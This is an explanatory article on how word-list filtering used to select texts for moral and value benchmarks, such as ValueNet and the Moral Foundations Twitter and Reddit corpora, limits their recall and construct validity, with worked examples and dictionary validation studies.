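# How Word-List Filtering Affects the Validity of AI Value Benchmarks

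## Value benchmarks, word lists and construct validity

A value benchmark is a fixed set of situations or questions that researchers use to measure which values an AI model expresses, recognises or acts on. One easy way to choose the situations is to search a very large collection of text, such as the posts on a forum, for words like "loyal", "harm" or "respect", and keep only the texts that contain at least one of them. The list of words is called a lexicon, or dictionary, and each word belongs to a category such as care or authority. The rule that keeps or drops texts is called a lexicon filter.

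Here are two invented descriptions of the same event:

> Dana knew she would betray Tom if she talked about his job search, and she talked about it all week.

> Tom told Dana over dinner that he was looking for another job and asked her to keep it to herself. By Monday everyone on his floor had heard it from her.

Suppose the filter's list holds eight words: loyal, solidarity, patriot, fidelity, betray, treason, disloyal and traitor. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this list to represent the moral concern of loyalty. The filter keeps the first description, a matched case, and drops the second, an unmatched one, though both raise the question of whether Dana wronged Tom. The second is arguably the better test, because the writer of the first has already named the wrong, while a model reading the second has to notice it unaided,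 which takes what psychologists call moral sensitivity.

### What the score is supposed to stand for

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users and policymakers want to know whether a model can do mathematics, and care about its score on a particular test only as a sign of that ability. Such a quality, which a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, is called a construct. Concern for fairness is also a construct, and testers can only infer it from what a person or a model says and does.

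Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct, the quality the test is meant to measure. If a model saw the answers to a mathematics test during training, a score of 95% is poor evidence that it can do mathematics. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of qualities such as personality, which, like values, cannot be observed directly to check the result.

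Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A value benchmark might have concern for loyalty as its phenomenon, a few thousand short situations as its task, and agreement with human verdicts as its metric. A lexicon filter changes the task but not the stated phenomenon or the metric, so a reader who looks only at the phenomenon and metric will not notice the filter.

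A word-list filter puts content coverage at risk, which is the part of construct validity concerned with how well the items represent the whole range of cases the construct applies to. For example, a loyalty test with items only about soldiers and flags covers patriotism but misses friendship. Bean and colleagues treat the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and their example from mathematics applies well to value benchmarks. Students sit the AIME without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Even if every problem in a benchmark built from the AIME is a good one, the sample is skewed towards easy numbers, so results on it will not predict how a model does with large, awkward ones.

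Benchmarks often choose items by rule. In the review, 46.2% of benchmarks selected at least some of their items from a larger set using specified rules, while 17.1% used at least some random sampling. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence for their benchmark's construct validity. The review also found that alignment benchmarks, the category closest to values, often target concepts with contested definitions, such as harmlessness. This makes coverage harder to judge, because people who disagree about what counts as harm will also disagree about which cases a test has left out.

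### Precision, recall and the base rate

Base rate, precision and recall together describe what a filter does to a source. Suppose a source holds 10,000 forum posts, of which 2,000 raise a moral issue. The base rate, the share of morally relevant texts before any filtering, is 20%. A filter keeps 1,000 posts, of which 800 raise a moral issue. Its precision, the share of kept texts that are relevant, is 80%. Its recall, the share of all relevant texts that it keeps, is 800 out of 2,000, or 40%.

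Someone who reads the 1,000 kept posts will be pleased with them, because four in five are usable, compared with one in five in a random draw. The other 1,200 morally relevant posts are among the 9,000 the filter discarded, which nobody will read, and the finished dataset has no record of the missing relevant posts.

The review by Bean and colleagues itself began with a word filter, and it shows that a filter's precision is usually better known than its recall. The reviewers started with 46,114 conference papers and kept the 2,189 that had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. Screening by a language model and then by 29 experts cut these to 445, so the precision of the keyword step was roughly one in five. The screening removed irrelevant papers but could not recover relevant ones that the filter had missed, such as a paper that described its benchmark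 only as a "test suite". Such omissions are probably tolerable in a literature review, because what authors call their work has little to do with how good it is. They may matter more when a word list selects descriptions of betrayal, because whether a writer uses the word "betray" may depend a good deal on the kind of betrayal.

### The theories behind the categories

Most lexicons in this field take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory is descriptive, sorting the intuitions behind people's moral judgments without ranking them. The table lists the five foundations, each with its concerns, as summarized by Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam in *Twentieth century morality* (2019), and some of the keywords that Nguyen and colleagues used for it.

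| Foundation | Concerns | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Care | cruelty, suffering, compassion | kindness, nurture, hurt, harm |
| Fairness | unfair treatment, cheating, reciprocity, rights | justice, prejudice, merit, favoritism |
| Loyalty | duties to one's group, self-sacrifice, betrayal | solidarity, patriot, betray, traitor |
| Authority | social order, hierarchy, obedience, tradition | obey, respect, disobey, chaos |
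| Purity (sanctity) | bodily and spiritual contagion, self-control, innocence | sacred, wholesome, depravity, unnatural |

Older papers call care "harm" and loyalty "ingroup". Each foundation has a virtue side and a vice side, so some studies count ten categories. A later version of the theory splits fairness into equality, a concern with equal outcomes, and proportionality, a concern that people get what they have earned. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, a collection of hand-labelled comments, uses that version.

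*A Survey on Modelling Morality for Text Analysis* (Reinig, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 116 papers and found that 84 used the theory. Twenty-five papers used dictionaries or hand-written rules, making this the second most common method after fine-tuned language models, which 29 papers used.

A smaller line of work uses ten values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power and tradition. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that are easy to pursue together next to each other and conflicting values, such as benevolence and power, on opposite sides. ValueNet, a dataset of everyday scenarios, uses this scheme. Some of these values are not moral in the usual sense. A person seeking a promotion, for example, expresses power without necessarily doing anything right or wrong. A word list that finds moral vocabulary may therefore miss Schwartz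 values, and vice versa.

### From a text to a number

A word-count method measures a psychological quality of a text by how often words from a lexicon occur in it. The program splits the text into tokens, roughly its words and punctuation marks. It looks up each token in the lexicon, often together with its dictionary form, so that "betrayed" matches "betray". Each match adds one to the count for that word's category. A word in two categories adds one to both, as "exploit" does for care and sanctity in the oldest moral lexicon. The program then divides each count by the number of tokens.

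The first description of Dana has twenty words, not counting punctuation, and one of them is on the list of eight, so its loyalty score is 1/20, or 0.05. The second description scores zero.

The look-up step can miss inflected forms of a listed word. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one widely used lexicon lists "desecrate" with all its inflected forms, but "deify" without "deified". A text about a "deified" leader therefore gets a hit for that word only if the programmer first reduced the words to their dictionary forms. The count also ignores grammar, so "she would never betray him" and "she would gladly betray him" both score one hit in five words.

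Some researchers skip the division. *Under renovation*, a 2025 study of Reddit users' posts, coded a post 1 for a category if it contained any word from that category, and 0 otherwise. It also merged virtue and vice words, partly because a word alone does not show whether the writer is upholding the value or rejecting it. A simple lexicon filter applies the same any-word rule, but the study used the rule to track how often moral topics came up from month to month and did not drop posts that scored zero.

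An any-word filter doesn't divide the number of hits by text length, so it favours long texts, which have more chances to contain a listed word by accident. In 6,800 posts about family disputes, Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of dictionary hits rose with post length, with correlations of 0.59, 0.72 and 0.98 for three lexicons. Dividing by length removed the pattern. One post in that collection, about 140 words long and on a sister's addiction, registered as a case of authority because it contains "refuses" once.

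### Where the lists came from

Psychologists used word lists to score text before the method was applied to morality. They score emotional and psychological features of text with a general program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), and the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) was an add-on for it. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) reported four studies on how moral concerns differ across the political spectrum, and in the last one they used the MFD to compare the language of religious sermons.

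Wheeler and colleagues describe how six researchers wrote down associations, synonyms and antonyms for the core ideas of each foundation. The researchers then deleted words with only a distant connection and words whose main meaning is not moral, such as "just", which usually means "only". Four raters then read passages containing some of the words and judged whether the context fitted. According to *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, the resulting list had 156 whole words and 168 word stems. A stem such as "venerat*" matches both "venerated" and "veneration", and with all stems written out the list comes to 591 words.

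Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released the MFD 2.0 in 2019 to expand on the earlier dictionary, which had only around 30 entries for each foundation's virtue or vice category. They started with words they considered typical of each foundation, then used a word embedding to find words used in similar ways. An embedding gives each word a vector, a long list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words with similar uses have similar vectors. The researchers checked the candidates by hand and ended with 2,104 words. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, put the average at about 210 words per virtue or vice category.

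The extended MFD (eMFD), published in 2021, used crowd workers instead of experts. Several hundred online workers were each assigned one foundation and highlighted passages in news articles where they saw it. A word's weight for a foundation is the share of its appearances that fell inside a highlight. "Suffer" has a care weight of 0.32 because workers assigned to care highlighted 32% of the appearances they read. The list has 3,270 words, each with five weights. A text's score is the average weight of its matching words, regardless of the text's length. This method also picks up associations that an expert would be unlikely to list. For example, "pocket" is among the highest-weighted words for care.

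Before crowd workers in that project saw any articles, the team excluded those without a word from the original MFD, to strengthen the moral signal. The workers' new judgments therefore came only from texts that contained at least one word from the old list. This probably did little damage, since the articles ran to at least 500 words and few of that length would contain no MFD word. The same rule would exclude a much larger share of scenarios that are only one or two sentences long.

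The lists agree less than their shared theory would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues found 281 words common to the MFD and the MFD 2.0, under half of the smaller list, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither. The word "betray" is a loyalty keyword in the set of eight above, but *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) includes an excerpt from the MFD 2.0 that puts it under cheating, the vice side of fairness. Dana's story would therefore become a loyalty item in the benchmark with the first list and a fairness item with the second.

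Distributed Dictionary Representation, or DDR, which Justin Garten and colleagues published in 2018, does away with the exact match. Part of the motive was that counts become unstable when the listed words are rare. As Wang and Inbar note in their work on the moral language of political elites, results then depend heavily on exactly which words are on the list. DDR needs only a few seed words per category. If the $n_f$ seed words of foundation $f$ have vectors $w_1, \dots, w_{n_f}$, their average represents the foundation:

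$$c_f = \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f} w_i$$

The average of the vectors of all the words in a document $d$ gives $c_d$ in the same way. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$s_{d,f} = \frac{c_d \cdot c_f}{\lVert c_d\rVert \, \lVert c_f\rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means that the document's words appear in contexts more like those of the seed words. Every text now gets a score, including the second description of Dana. To use DDR as a filter, somebody must still choose a cut-off, and the filter then excludes any text below it, just as a word-list filter excludes any text without a listed word. The scores also depend on the choice of seed words. *The seven virtues of Samurai*, a 2026 study of moral concerns in texts, gives this weakness as a reason for using whole questionnaire items instead. Averaging is also a problem, because one sentence of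 wrongdoing in a long and otherwise mundane post changes the average very little.

### Scoring a text and choosing a text

All of these instruments began as ways of scoring texts. The *other materials* page of the Moral Foundations website offers the MFD for measuring the proportions of virtue and vice words in any body of text that interests a researcher. In this use, the researcher already has the texts and wants to compare them. This requires evidence that texts with higher scores have more moral content, as judged by human readers. Misses do limited harm as long as they occur at the same rate across the texts. For example, if the list overlooks half of the loyalty talk in both Unitarian and Baptist sermons, the comparison still correctly shows which church talks about loyalty more.

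Using a word list to choose which texts enter a dataset requires different evidence from using it to score them. The filter either keeps a text or excludes it for good, so a benchmark builder needs to know the filter's recall and whether the relevant texts it drops resemble the ones it keeps. If they do, the filter only makes the dataset smaller. If the dropped texts are subtler, or come from people who describe what happened without naming it, the benchmark measures something narrower than its name suggests. A good correlation between word scores and human ratings shows neither the recall nor whether the dropped texts are different, because a lexicon can rank sermons well and still drop most everyday situations in which someone lets down a friend.

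Conversely, a long, loose word list that would be unsuitable for scoring may work well as a first filter, provided that people read the texts it selects and remove the irrelevant ones. Human labelling after filtering is common and makes a dataset look carefully built. It raises precision, but it cannot recover relevant texts that the filter excluded.

Anyone who builds or judges a word-filtered benchmark first has to trace which word list filtered which source, and at what stage. They then need to test how well the list selected texts. Finally, they have to go back through the discarded texts, which is laborious, to estimate how many relevant cases they contain and of what kind. That estimate determines whether the builder can correct the dataset or must narrow the claim based on it.

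## How a word list selects the scenarios

People who build moral datasets filter because moral talk is rare and paying people to read text is expensive. In 2023 a group of psychologists reported three estimates of how common moral talk is. First they asked 581 Americans, recruited online, how much of their daily conversation touched on morality. They asked in several ways, and the answers averaged 21.5%. Next, they used a phone app to record a few moments of sound at intervals through the day from 542 people. At least three research assistants judged each of the 50,961 transcripts, and they found moral content in 4.7%. Finally, the psychologists examined 111,886 Facebook posts. These were too many to read, so they trained a language model on roughly 7,000 hand-labelled posts and used it to label the rest. The model marked 2.2% as moral.

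Neither of the two lower figures is a reliable base rate for a benchmark builder. The people with the app came from groups the psychologists already had access to, including breast cancer patients and the recently separated. The Facebook figure depends on a model. To train it, the psychologists chose 3,500 posts at random and, because they expected few of those to be moral, another 3,500 from the 5% that DDR scored as most similar to the Moral Foundations Dictionary. A model trained this way may miss moral posts in plainer words, which would make 2.2% too low. Both studies also counted moral talk, whereas a benchmark needs morally relevant situations, whether or not they include such talk.

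A filter would save a lot of work even if the true share of moral posts were several times higher than 2.2%. At 2.2%, finding 1,000 moral posts by random draw means reading about 45,000 posts, or some 136,000 readings with three readers per post. At 10%, it would still take 30,000 readings. A filter that raised the share to one in three would reduce this to 3,000 posts and 9,000 readings, which a small team of students can manage.

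### ValueNet

The procedure is easiest to follow in ValueNet, the dataset of everyday scenarios for the ten Schwartz values. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built it to train chatbots that take a person's values into account, but others have since used it to test AI models.

Qiu and colleagues used Social-Chem-101 as their source. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) introduced this collection of everyday situations, each paired with rules of thumb about how to behave. A typical situation is wanting to call the police on one's neighbours. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) lists where the situations came from: a Reddit forum for confessions; another Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong; the advice column *Dear Abby*; and a set of five-sentence stories about daily life. Qiu and colleagues call the collection large-scale but don't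 give its size. r/AmITheAsshole alone supplied around 30,000 situations, according to *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022).

People write to three of those four places because something is troubling them, so rarity is unlikely to have been the main problem here. The keywords were probably used to decide which of the ten values to ask about. Four workers judging a scenario against all ten values would make 40 judgments, but only four if they were asked about a single value whose keyword had turned up. For the scenarios that ended up in ValueNet, this reduces the total from about 855,000 judgments to about 85,000.

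Qiu and colleagues assembled three sets of keywords for each value:

1. Words from Schwartz's own definitions. For benevolence his text lists helpful, honest, forgiving, responsible, loyal, true friendship and mature love. For power it lists authority, wealth and social power.
2. Words from Datamuse, an online word-association tool. These were words similar in meaning to the first set, words that people often use to describe them, and words that they bring to mind.
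3. Words close to the first set in GloVe, a widely used word embedding.

People then checked the lists by hand. The second and third sets broaden the search, but every word in them was included because of its association with a word that names a value. The invented story about Tom and Dana describes a broken confidence with the ordinary phrases "keep it to herself" and "had heard it from her", neither of which is likely to appear among the neighbours of "loyal" or "honest".

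Next, a program reduced the words to dictionary forms and then to stems, and retrieved the scenarios that matched a keyword. Stemming causes some false matches. One common stemmer cuts "responsible", "responsibility" and "response" all to "respons", so a search for "responsible" could also return a scenario about a slow response to a text message.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then read the scenarios with the value's definition on screen. They answered "yes" if a scenario served the value, "no" if it went against it, and "unrelated" if it did neither. Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed a qualification test, and four of them judged each scenario. They agreed 64.9% of the time, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Qiu and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which at least three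 of the four agreed. The remaining 21,374 scenarios average 12 tokens, so a typical one has about a dozen places where a listed word could appear.

The "unrelated" label tests precision. Workers can use it to mark scenarios that a keyword pulled in by accident, and the share marked this way measures how often the keywords select irrelevant scenarios. The procedure has no similar test for recall, which would have required showing the workers some of the scenarios that the search left out. The ten-part structure, which Qiu and colleagues expect to give comprehensive coverage of human values, ensures that each of the ten values has some items. But it does not affect whether the benevolence items, for example, include the many kindnesses and betrayals that people describe without using any word from the list.

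A keyword can have little to do with why a scenario matters. *ValueDCG* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) includes a scenario in which the writer tells their mother that she cannot be "under the influence of weed" while looking after a young child. ValueNet files it under power, with the label "yes", most likely because of the word "influence", which here is part of a fixed phrase about intoxication. The label is still defensible, since the writer is imposing a rule on a parent. But most readers would say the scenario is about a child's safety, which a label for power does not record.

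The three-out-of-four rule is a second filter. Qiu and colleagues wanted attitudes that people commonly share, which is a sensible aim for a chatbot. In a benchmark, however, the same rule removes the scenarios on which decent people disagree, which are often the ones a tester would most like to see a model handle. To get more neutral examples for one of the two alternative versions of the dataset, Qiu and colleagues took items on which the workers had agreed less and labelled them "unrelated". A scenario that two workers saw as loyal and two as disloyal would therefore enter this augmented version as unrelated to loyalty.

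### The Twitter and Reddit corpora

Two collections labelled for the moral foundations filter by similarity score instead of exact match. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published 35,108 tweets on seven topics. They chose topics they expected to contain a lot of moral argument, and collected the tweets for most topics by hashtag, by the accounts people followed or mentioned, or, for one topic, by a lexicon of hate speech. Even so, too few of the tweets had moral content for random sampling to work.

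The researchers computed DDR scores for each tweet on ten categories, the virtue and vice of each foundation. For every topic, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets in each category and 500 more with scores near zero. This gave about 5,500 tweets per topic before they removed duplicates, of which only about one in eleven came from outside the high scorers. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet. The table shows the share that the annotators judged non-moral, calculated from the published counts.

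| Topic | Tweets | Non-moral |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy | 4,591 | 19% |
| Black Lives Matter | 5,257 | 30% |
| #MeToo | 4,891 | 33% |
| All Lives Matter | 4,424 | 39% |
| 2016 US election | 5,358 | 47% |
| Baltimore protests | 5,593 | 69% |
| Hate speech and offensive language | 4,961 | 90% |

The same procedure produced a set that was about four-fifths moral for one topic and one-tenth moral for another. Part of the reason is that a "top 500" rule sets no minimum score. It selects the 500 highest-scoring tweets per category even if the pool contains only a handful of moral ones. The Baltimore pool contained all tweets from cities with protests, unfiltered by hashtag, so much of it was presumably about other things. A word list had already filtered the hate speech tweets before DDR was applied, yet annotators found nothing moral in nine out of ten of them. Readers therefore learn very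 little about a dataset's precision from the fact that it "used DDR to find moral content" unless they also have the annotators' labels.

In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues adapted the method for 16,123 Reddit comments. They chose 12 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, where they expected a wide range of moral concerns, and sorted them into US politics, French politics and everyday life. They dropped comments from bots and comments shorter than 10 tokens. For US politics and everyday life, they required a comment score of at least 10, meaning other users had voted the comment up. For French politics, they required similar engagement and a keyword such as the name of a presidential candidate.

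The vote threshold also selects for values. A comment in a political forum usually reaches a score of 10 because the regulars like its message. Moral views that are unpopular in r/Conservative or r/antiwork therefore had less chance of entering the corpus, however they were worded.

After these steps, the share of moral comments was still too low for random sampling, so Trager and colleagues used DDR. They scored every comment against a list of seed words and found the 95th percentile score for each moral concern. They then drew half of the comments in each of the three groups from above that threshold and half from below. For a single concern, the 5% of comments above the threshold supply half of the sample, so each is 19 times as likely to be selected as a comment below it.

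Taking half the sample from below the cutoff improves on ValueNet. Annotators saw thousands of comments with word scores below it, so the corpus holds some evidence about what the filter would have missed. A researcher who knew which half each comment came from could also reweight the sample to resemble the pool.

Annotators labelled 10,220 of the 16,123 comments (63%) non-moral. As with the tweets, the share varied widely by source: one in three comments in r/relationship_advice were non-moral, compared with 86% in r/nostalgia. The published counts are by subreddit and don't separate comments above the cutoff from those below it, so they can't be used to calculate the precision of the DDR step alone.

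Among the moral comments the categories are very uneven. A comment can carry more than one label, and these are the totals by majority vote:

| Label | Comments |
|---|---|
| Thin morality | 2,414 |
| Care | 2,032 |
| Equality | 1,325 |
| Authority | 1,047 |
| Proportionality | 983 |
| Loyalty | 598 |
| Purity | 323 |

"Thin morality" is a moral judgment that doesn't clearly appeal to any moral foundation, such as saying only that somebody's behaviour was wrong. It is the largest group, even though the seed words represented the foundations.

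Purity has fewer than a sixth as many comments as care. Trager and colleagues set a separate 95th-percentile cutoff for each concern, so the cutoff did not allow fewer comments for purity. Either people on these forums seldom voice purity concerns, or the purity seed words mostly select comments about something else. The totals are not enough to tell which. When researchers use the corpus as a test, the small number of purity comments makes purity scores less certain. If a model labels half of the comments in each category correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points for care (2,032 comments) and more than 5 for purity (323 comments). Some forums have no comments for some concerns. For example, r/geopolitics has none for purity.

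### What later evaluations inherit

The Reddit corpus was created for studying moral language. The current version of the paper also presents it as a benchmark for evaluating AI alignment, and uses it to measure how well two language models, Llama 3 and Ministral, reproduce the annotators' labels. This tests whether a model recognises values in text, which is one of the things value benchmarks measure. The paper lists several groups that had already used the corpus this way, including Rathje and colleagues (2024), who compared labels from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the human ones. It discloses its sampling method, and its disclaimer names the criteria for choosing comments as a possible source of bias, but it does not specify the direction of that bias.

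A dataset's name is a poor guide to where its texts came from or how they were filtered. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas et al., 2025) is a benchmark of moral reasoning built from 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. The tweets come from existing hate speech datasets, and 572 of the 704 English ones come from a single collection of offensive language. The benchmark therefore does not inherit the DDR filter from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, although its name is short for "Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus with Explanations" and the Reddit paper describes it as based on that corpus.

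MFTCXplain took over the coding guide, the instructions that tell annotators what to count as moral. According to the updated guide, people commonly express moral concerns without any explicitly moral word, as when a sports fan promises to stand by the team whatever the score. The benchmark avoids filtering by word list but filters by topic instead, because its builders chose tweets for their relevance to hate speech. About half the tweets are hateful, and the moral concerns in the set are the ones that come up when people insult groups or object to such insults. The models tested, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, did well at spotting hate speech, but their F1 for moral categories, a score that combines precision and recall, rarely passed 0.35. This result concerns moral language in and around hate speech and may not apply to other situations, such as a quarrel between flatmates.

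Zhang and colleagues used ValueNet to test whether four Llama models understand human values. They accurately describe the dataset as texts that human annotators labelled for Schwartz's values, but they don't mention the keyword search that selected those texts. They took up to 500 texts per value and asked each model whether each text fitted the value, did not fit it, or was unrelated to it. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, agreed with the human label on 94.4% of conformity items and 87.1% of benevolence items, but on only 32.4% for power, 23.2% for self-direction and 14.3% for security. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have weakened the models' grasp of potentially risky values.

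The 14.3% score may have an explanation other than safety training. A model that guessed at random among three answers would get about 33%, so a score this low suggests a systematic mismatch between how the model interprets the question and how the items were labeled. Qiu and colleagues had already found a similar weakness on power in BERT, a small language model from 2018 that had no safety training. After they trained it on ValueNet itself, its accuracy reached 0.83 on conformity but only 0.33 to 0.41 on power, depending on the version of the dataset. The power items seem to be harder or noisier than the conformity items, possibly because of accidental matches like "under the influence" or a different mix of "yes", "no" and "unrelated" labels. Nobody can separate these two causes using the published scores, but any comparison between values on this dataset partly reflects differences between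 the ten keyword searches that selected the items.

*EAVIT* (2025), a method for identifying values in text, used the augmented version of ValueNet as one of three test sets. A system tested on it therefore loses points for detecting a value in a scenario the workers disagreed on. EAVIT's summary of the dataset gives the number of texts and the ten values. It describes every text as related to a value, although many are labeled "unrelated".

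The filter can also affect models trained on the filtered data, and therefore findings about people. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) trained a value classifier on ValueNet and a dataset of arguments, treating "unrelated" as a sign that the value plays no apparent role. It then ran the classifier on 11.4 million comments by 19,000 Reddit users to build a value profile of each user, according to *Whose Values?* (2025). ValueNet's keyword search had selected many of the classifier's training examples, though not the Reddit comments. If the classifier learned to recognise benevolence mainly from words associated with it, the profiles will understate the benevolence of users who express kindness in other words. The argument data may have corrected some of this, since it came from a different source.

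*Value FULCRA* (2023) criticises ValueNet and similar datasets for containing what humans wrote rather than what language models do, and for covering daily life rather than the specialised situations that matter for AI safety. Both are fair criticisms of which texts the builders searched, but neither addresses which of those texts they left out.

### How common word filtering is

Word-list filtering is the main way of selecting texts for datasets labeled with moral foundations. MFTCXplain lists four earlier datasets of this kind, which contain 58,092 texts in total. The Twitter and Reddit corpora account for 51,231 of those, or 88%. But both corpora come from the same laboratory at the University of Southern California and use mostly the same sampling method, so they are better evidence of one group's practice than of a general habit.

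Most tests built on Schwartz's values don't seem to start from filtered text. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports that most recent work adapting value surveys to language models uses survey questions or value-laden prompts. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) cites ten studies that used Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire to profile models, check how stable their answers are, or compare those answers with their decisions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes 242 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, and assigns each to one or more of the ten values.

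Other benchmark builders generate their scenarios from a grid. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) crosses 12 countries with 11 social topics to get 132 scenarios, then pairs each with 56 detailed values and two actions per value, for a total of 14,784 actions. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the same grid with two scenes for each country and topic, for a total of 29,568 actions. These designs discard no texts, so there is no filter recall to check. Their coverage depends on whether the grid and the generator produce the situations people face.

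The available evidence doesn't show what percentage of value benchmarks use word lists to select items. Bean and colleagues found that 46.2% of benchmarks choose items by rule, but that figure covers all kinds of rules and subjects, and word lists for values are a small part of it. Word filters were used to select most of the English text labeled for moral foundations and to build at least one widely reused dataset of Schwartz values. A reliable percentage would require someone to read how each value benchmark's items were found, including any borrowed from an earlier dataset.

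## How well moral word counts agree with human readers

The first evidence for the validity of moral word counts came from church sermons. Graham and colleagues ran their Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) over sermons from Christian congregations in the United States. They expected liberal preachers to use more words for care and fairness, and conservative preachers to use more words for loyalty, authority and purity. Coders who did not know where the texts came from then rated passages that contained the listed words. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results confirmed the expectation.

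The coders' check was sensible, because a listed word can appear in a passage about something else, and only a reader can tell. But the coders read only passages that contained a listed word, so they could judge the list's precision but not its recall. If a preacher told the story of Judas without saying "betray" or "traitor", both the count and the check would have missed it.

Graham and colleagues also warned that the MFD had failed to extract distinctive moral content from convention speeches by Republican and Democratic candidates. They chose sermons because preachers discuss moral values openly and give advice on how to live. Rehbein and colleagues complain that later researchers mostly ignored this warning and treated the MFD as valid for any kind of text. Reddit posts about everyday disputes, such as a flatmate not paying the rent, probably resemble sermons even less than convention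 speeches do.

### German manifestos

Rehbein and colleagues tested the lists on the kind of text that Graham and colleagues had warned about. They took what six German parties wrote about migration, culture and the media in their manifestos for the 2021 election. The 18 texts, one for each party and topic, had 17,881 tokens in total.

Two master's students in linguistics read every text and highlighted each value, act or goal that the party presented as good or bad. One marked 1,084 spans and the other 1,144. They agreed fairly well on where the moral language was, since 75% to 80% of one student's spans overlapped with one of the other's. They agreed less on where spans began and ended, and under half matched exactly.

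A program then grouped similar spans, and four trained coders assigned up to two moral foundations to each. All four chose the same label for 50.6% of the spans, and at least three did for 79.7%. Rehbein and colleagues kept the labels that at least three coders chose.

The researchers compared the students' scores with those from five dictionaries: the MFD, the MFD 2.0, the eMFD, and the German and English versions of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary, whose creators tuned it to political text. They applied the English dictionaries to machine translations of the manifestos. Every text received one score per foundation from each student and each dictionary, and the researchers tested whether these scores rose and fell together across the 18 texts.

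The two students' scores correlated between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on the foundation. No dictionary's scores correlated significantly with the students' on all four foundations tested (care, fairness, loyalty and authority). The students found no purity language in the manifestos. The English political dictionary did best, with significant correlations on every foundation except authority. Its German version, which was run on the original text, had weakly significant correlations on two. German compound words may be part of the reason. For example, a list that contains only "Freiheit" (freedom) will not match "Rundfunkfreiheit" (freedom of broadcasting).

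The gap between people and dictionaries is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The same four coders assigned the foundation labels to both students' spans, so the figures of 0.79 to 0.98 mostly measure whether the students agreed on where the moral language was, not whether they independently agreed on which foundation it expressed. With only 18 texts, a correlation also has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so a dictionary with a true correlation of 0.4 with human readers would fail the test more often than not. Rehbein and colleagues plot the dictionaries' significance levels but not their correlations, so "not significant" could mean anything from no relation to a moderate one.

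They conclude that dictionaries are not a valid way to examine morality in text. Their reading of individual matches supports this better than the correlations do. On authority, the human coders gave the highest scores to the far-right AfD and, to a lesser extent, the conservative CDU/CSU, for demands such as strict punishment of false statements in asylum cases. The MFD gave high scores to the Greens because their manifesto contained words like "legal", "authorities" and "position". It counted the sentence "Non-profit journalism needs legal certainty", for example. On purity, the words "sickness", "preserve" and "exploited" raised the MFD's scores for two parties' texts on culture, in passages about matters such as sick pay for artists.

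Some matches were correct by accident. The phrase "fighting the causes of flight" expresses concern for refugees, and the coders labelled it as care. The dictionaries counted it as a vice under care because it contains the word "fighting". When Rehbein and colleagues merged virtues and vices, the phrase counted toward the correct foundation. Many other phrases matched nothing, since only about a fifth of the spans explicitly named a value.

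### One text, two scores

Researchers also have to choose how to turn matches into a score, and Rehbein and colleagues tried two common formulas. Let $n_f$ be the number of words in a text that the lexicon lists under foundation $f$, and let $N$ be the number of words in the text. The first formula, from the original MFD, gives the matches per hundred words:

$$A_f = 100 \times \frac{n_f}{N}$$

The second, based on the software released with the eMFD, gives the foundation's share of all the matches in the text:

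$$B_f = \frac{n_f}{\sum_g n_g}$$

Here is an invented manifesto passage of 20 words:

> We will protect people who flee from war. Our towns have a tradition of welcome, and we will keep it.

Suppose a lexicon lists "protect" and "war" under care, "tradition" under authority, and none of the other words. The first formula gives 100 × 2/20 = 10 for care and 100 × 1/20 = 5 for authority. The second gives 2/3 (0.67) for care and 1/3 (0.33) for authority.

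If the party changes "tradition" to "history", which is not on the list, the passage still expresses as much care as before. The first formula's care score stays at 10, but the second's rises from 0.67 to 1. If the party instead adds 20 words about bus timetables, the first formula's care score halves to 5 and the second's stays at 0.67. A researcher who ranks parties by their concern for refugees could therefore get a different order from each formula, even with the same lexicon.

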